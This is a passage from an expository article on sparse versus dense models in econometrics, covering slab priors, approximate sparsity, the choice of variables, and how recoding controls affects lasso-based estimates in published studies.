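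Fava and Lopes attribute the change to the fact that a heavy-tailed slab gives less probability to coefficients near zero, so including a predictor differs more from excluding it. This is true when the two slabs have the same scale, but Fava and Lopes's prior gives them the same variance for any given q and R². A Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom is then a third denser at zero than a normal one, so the explanation is incomplete at best. Giannone and colleagues also tried a heavier-tailed slab, a mixture of a narrow and a wide normal distribution, and report results similar to their original ones. The apparent number of relevant predictors can depend on the shape of the slab, but not every heavy-tailed slab makes the data look sparse.

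In the third experiment, Fava and Lopes simulated 68 observations of 16 predictors, three of which mattered. With little noise, both the normal and the Student-t slabs picked out the right three. When the noise had a standard deviation of 2.25, so that the predictors explained about 28% of the variation, the normal slab gave two irrelevant predictors inclusion probabilities above 50%. The heaviest-tailed slab gave no irrelevant predictor a probability above 50%, but it gave one of the three relevant predictors a probability below 50%. Fava and Lopes simulated only one data set for each noise level, so the experiment illustrates the trade-off but doesn't measure how often either error occurs.

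Fava and Lopes say that they do not contradict the original conclusion, and they agree that economists should not assume sparsity. But they argue that the method cannot establish density either. Gelman later gave this kind of sensitivity to the prior as a reason sparse models can be more stable than complex ones. The experiments did not test which slab gives better forecasts, and a slab that makes the model look sparser does not necessarily improve its forecasts.

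### A few large effects and many tiny ones

Part of the difficulty is that exact sparsity is a stricter condition than most methods need. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2010), in *Inference for High-Dimensional Sparse Econometric Models*, call exact sparsity unrealistic and replace it with approximate sparsity. They write the true regression function as

f(zᵢ) = xᵢ′β + rᵢ,

where at most s of the β's are non-zero and rᵢ is what the sparse model misses. The model is approximately sparse if

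√(average of rᵢ²) ≤ Kσ√(s/n)

for some constant K, with s small compared with n/log p, where p is the number of predictors. Every predictor may have some effect, but the effects left out must together be no larger than the error from estimating the s coefficients kept, up to the constant.

In the running example, suppose five coefficients are 0.30 and K is 1. The other 95 predictors may then explain a variance of up to 5/200 = 0.025, which allows each a coefficient of 0.016, less than a quarter of a standard error. It would take about 15,000 observations for one such coefficient to be two standard errors from zero.

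Testing the 95 coefficients together helps, but 200 observations are still too few to reliably distinguish coefficients that are all zero from coefficients that are all 0.016. If each estimate is measured in standard errors, the sum of the squared estimates averages 95 in the first case, with a standard deviation of about 14, and 100 in the second. With 1,500 observations, the second average would be about 132, nearly three standard deviations above 95. A researcher could therefore learn that some small effects exist with far less data than it would take to learn which predictors have them.

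Giannone and colleagues simulated this situation, with five large coefficients and 95 tiny ones that explained the same small variance as here. Their method usually estimated q at about 5%, even though every coefficient was non-zero. They count this as a success, since the tiny effects are close to noise. A low q is therefore evidence that a few effects are large enough to detect, but there could also be any number of tiny ones.

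The difference matters little for forecasting. Dropping the 95 predictors adds 0.025 to the expected squared forecast error, shrinking their coefficients by the best possible amount adds 0.024, and estimating them by least squares adds 0.475. Dropping the predictors would add far more error if the coefficients were 0.05, as an earlier example showed. The condition does not strictly exclude that case, because K can be any constant. Approximate sparsity is therefore easier to use in theorems than to check in a single sample.

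### Sparsity depends on the choice of variables

A model can be sparse in one set of variables and dense in another. In the running example, suppose the outcome depends only on one combination of the 100 predictors,

c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀)/10,

with a coefficient of 0.50. In terms of c and 99 other suitable combinations, the model has one non-zero coefficient. In terms of the original predictors, it has 100 coefficients of 0.05. The forecasts from the true model are identical.

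The choice of variables matters a great deal for estimation. The coefficient of c is seven standard errors from zero, so a sparse method would easily select c, with an expected squared error of about 0.005. Each original coefficient is less than one standard error from zero, so a sparse method would drop nearly all the original predictors and lose almost all of the explained variance of 0.25. Ridge regression gives the same forecast with either set of variables if the combinations are uncorrelated and have the same variance as the original predictors.

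Economists often use such combinations. The first principal component of a set of predictors is the weighted sum that captures as much of their variation as possible. Giannone and colleagues point out that a model with only this component is sparse in the components but dense in the original variables, because the component draws on all of them. They studied the original variables, partly because in hindsight there is always some combination that makes the model sparse. Asking whether a model is sparse is therefore meaningful only for variables chosen before looking at the outcome. Their finding of density does not rule out that a few well-chosen components would forecast well.

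Transformations of a single variable raise the same issue. Belloni and colleagues approximated the average log wage at each level of schooling in the 2000 US census. A polynomial with five terms had a typical error of 0.12. When they used the lasso to select five terms from a larger list and refitted those terms by least squares, the error was 0.04. The selected terms allowed the slope to change abruptly at 16, 17 and 19 years of schooling, where a smooth polynomial fits badly.

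### Recoding the controls

Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2025), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, show how much such choices can affect published results. They study estimates of particular effects, not forecasts. Economists estimating the effect of one variable often include hundreds of others, called controls, to rule out alternative explanations. A popular approach uses the lasso to find the controls that predict either the outcome or the variable of interest, then runs least squares with only those controls.

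The selection can depend on arbitrary coding decisions. Suppose a regression uses state indicators, and 49 of the 50 states have the same average outcome. The researcher has to leave out one state as the reference. If that state is one of the 49, only one state coefficient is non-zero, but if it is the unusual state, all 49 coefficients are. Least squares gives the same estimate of the main effect either way, but the lasso may not.

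Kolesár and colleagues recoded the controls in three published applications. The first estimates the effect of abortion on crime, and its controls contain redundant columns that a researcher could remove in about three trillion ways. The choice of which columns to remove moved the estimate by 1.2 to 1.9 standard errors, depending on the crime. In a study of Black workers' move into semi-skilled jobs after the Second World War, the estimate ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, a spread of more than three standard errors. In the third application, on moral values and votes for Donald Trump, the choice of reference categories moved the estimate by only a third to a half of a standard error.

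Subtracting different constants from the controls before squaring and multiplying them also changed the estimates a lot. In the crime application, the estimated effect on murder ranged from −0.34 to 0.13.

A sparse coding is also unlikely to arise by accident. Kolesár and colleagues start from a model with one non-zero coefficient and replace its variables with random combinations like those above. With 50 or more variables, the probability that the new model is even approximately sparse is of the order of 10⁻²¹ or less. Researchers do not choose codings at random from so large a set, but the calculation shows why a software's default coding cannot be relied on to produce sparsity. Only one of the 50 most cited papers that used these methods stated how it had coded its controls.

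They also propose two tests of sparsity for regressions with fewer controls than observations:

- The residual test compares the fit of the lasso with that of least squares. If the model is sparse, the controls that the lasso drops should improve the fit only by about as much as noise would.
- The Hausman test compares the two estimates of the main effect. If the model is sparse, they should differ only by sampling error.

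At least one test rejected sparsity for six of the seven outcomes in the three applications. For five outcomes, at least one test rejected it under every coding tried.

The murder data appear in both debates, and the findings are compatible. Giannone and colleagues found that few controls were needed to predict murder rates. The residual test does not reject sparsity for that regression (p = 43%), but it does for the regression of the abortion rate on the controls (p = 0.4%). The second regression matters for estimating the effect of abortion, but not for forecasting murders.

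Kolesár and colleagues recommend least squares unless the number of controls is close to the number of observations, because that method estimates a single effect without relying on sparsity. This advice does not carry over to forecasting. The crime regressions have 294 controls and 576 observations. Estimating that many coefficients by least squares would roughly double the expected squared forecast error, according to the formula for randomly drawn predictors given at the start.

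Kolesár and colleagues add that sensitivity to coding is less of a problem for prediction, because average accuracy over many forecasts may be stable even when individual forecasts change. Forecasters can also test on held-out data whether the original series or their principal components predict better, whereas a researcher estimating the effect of abortion on crime has no held-out record of the true effect.
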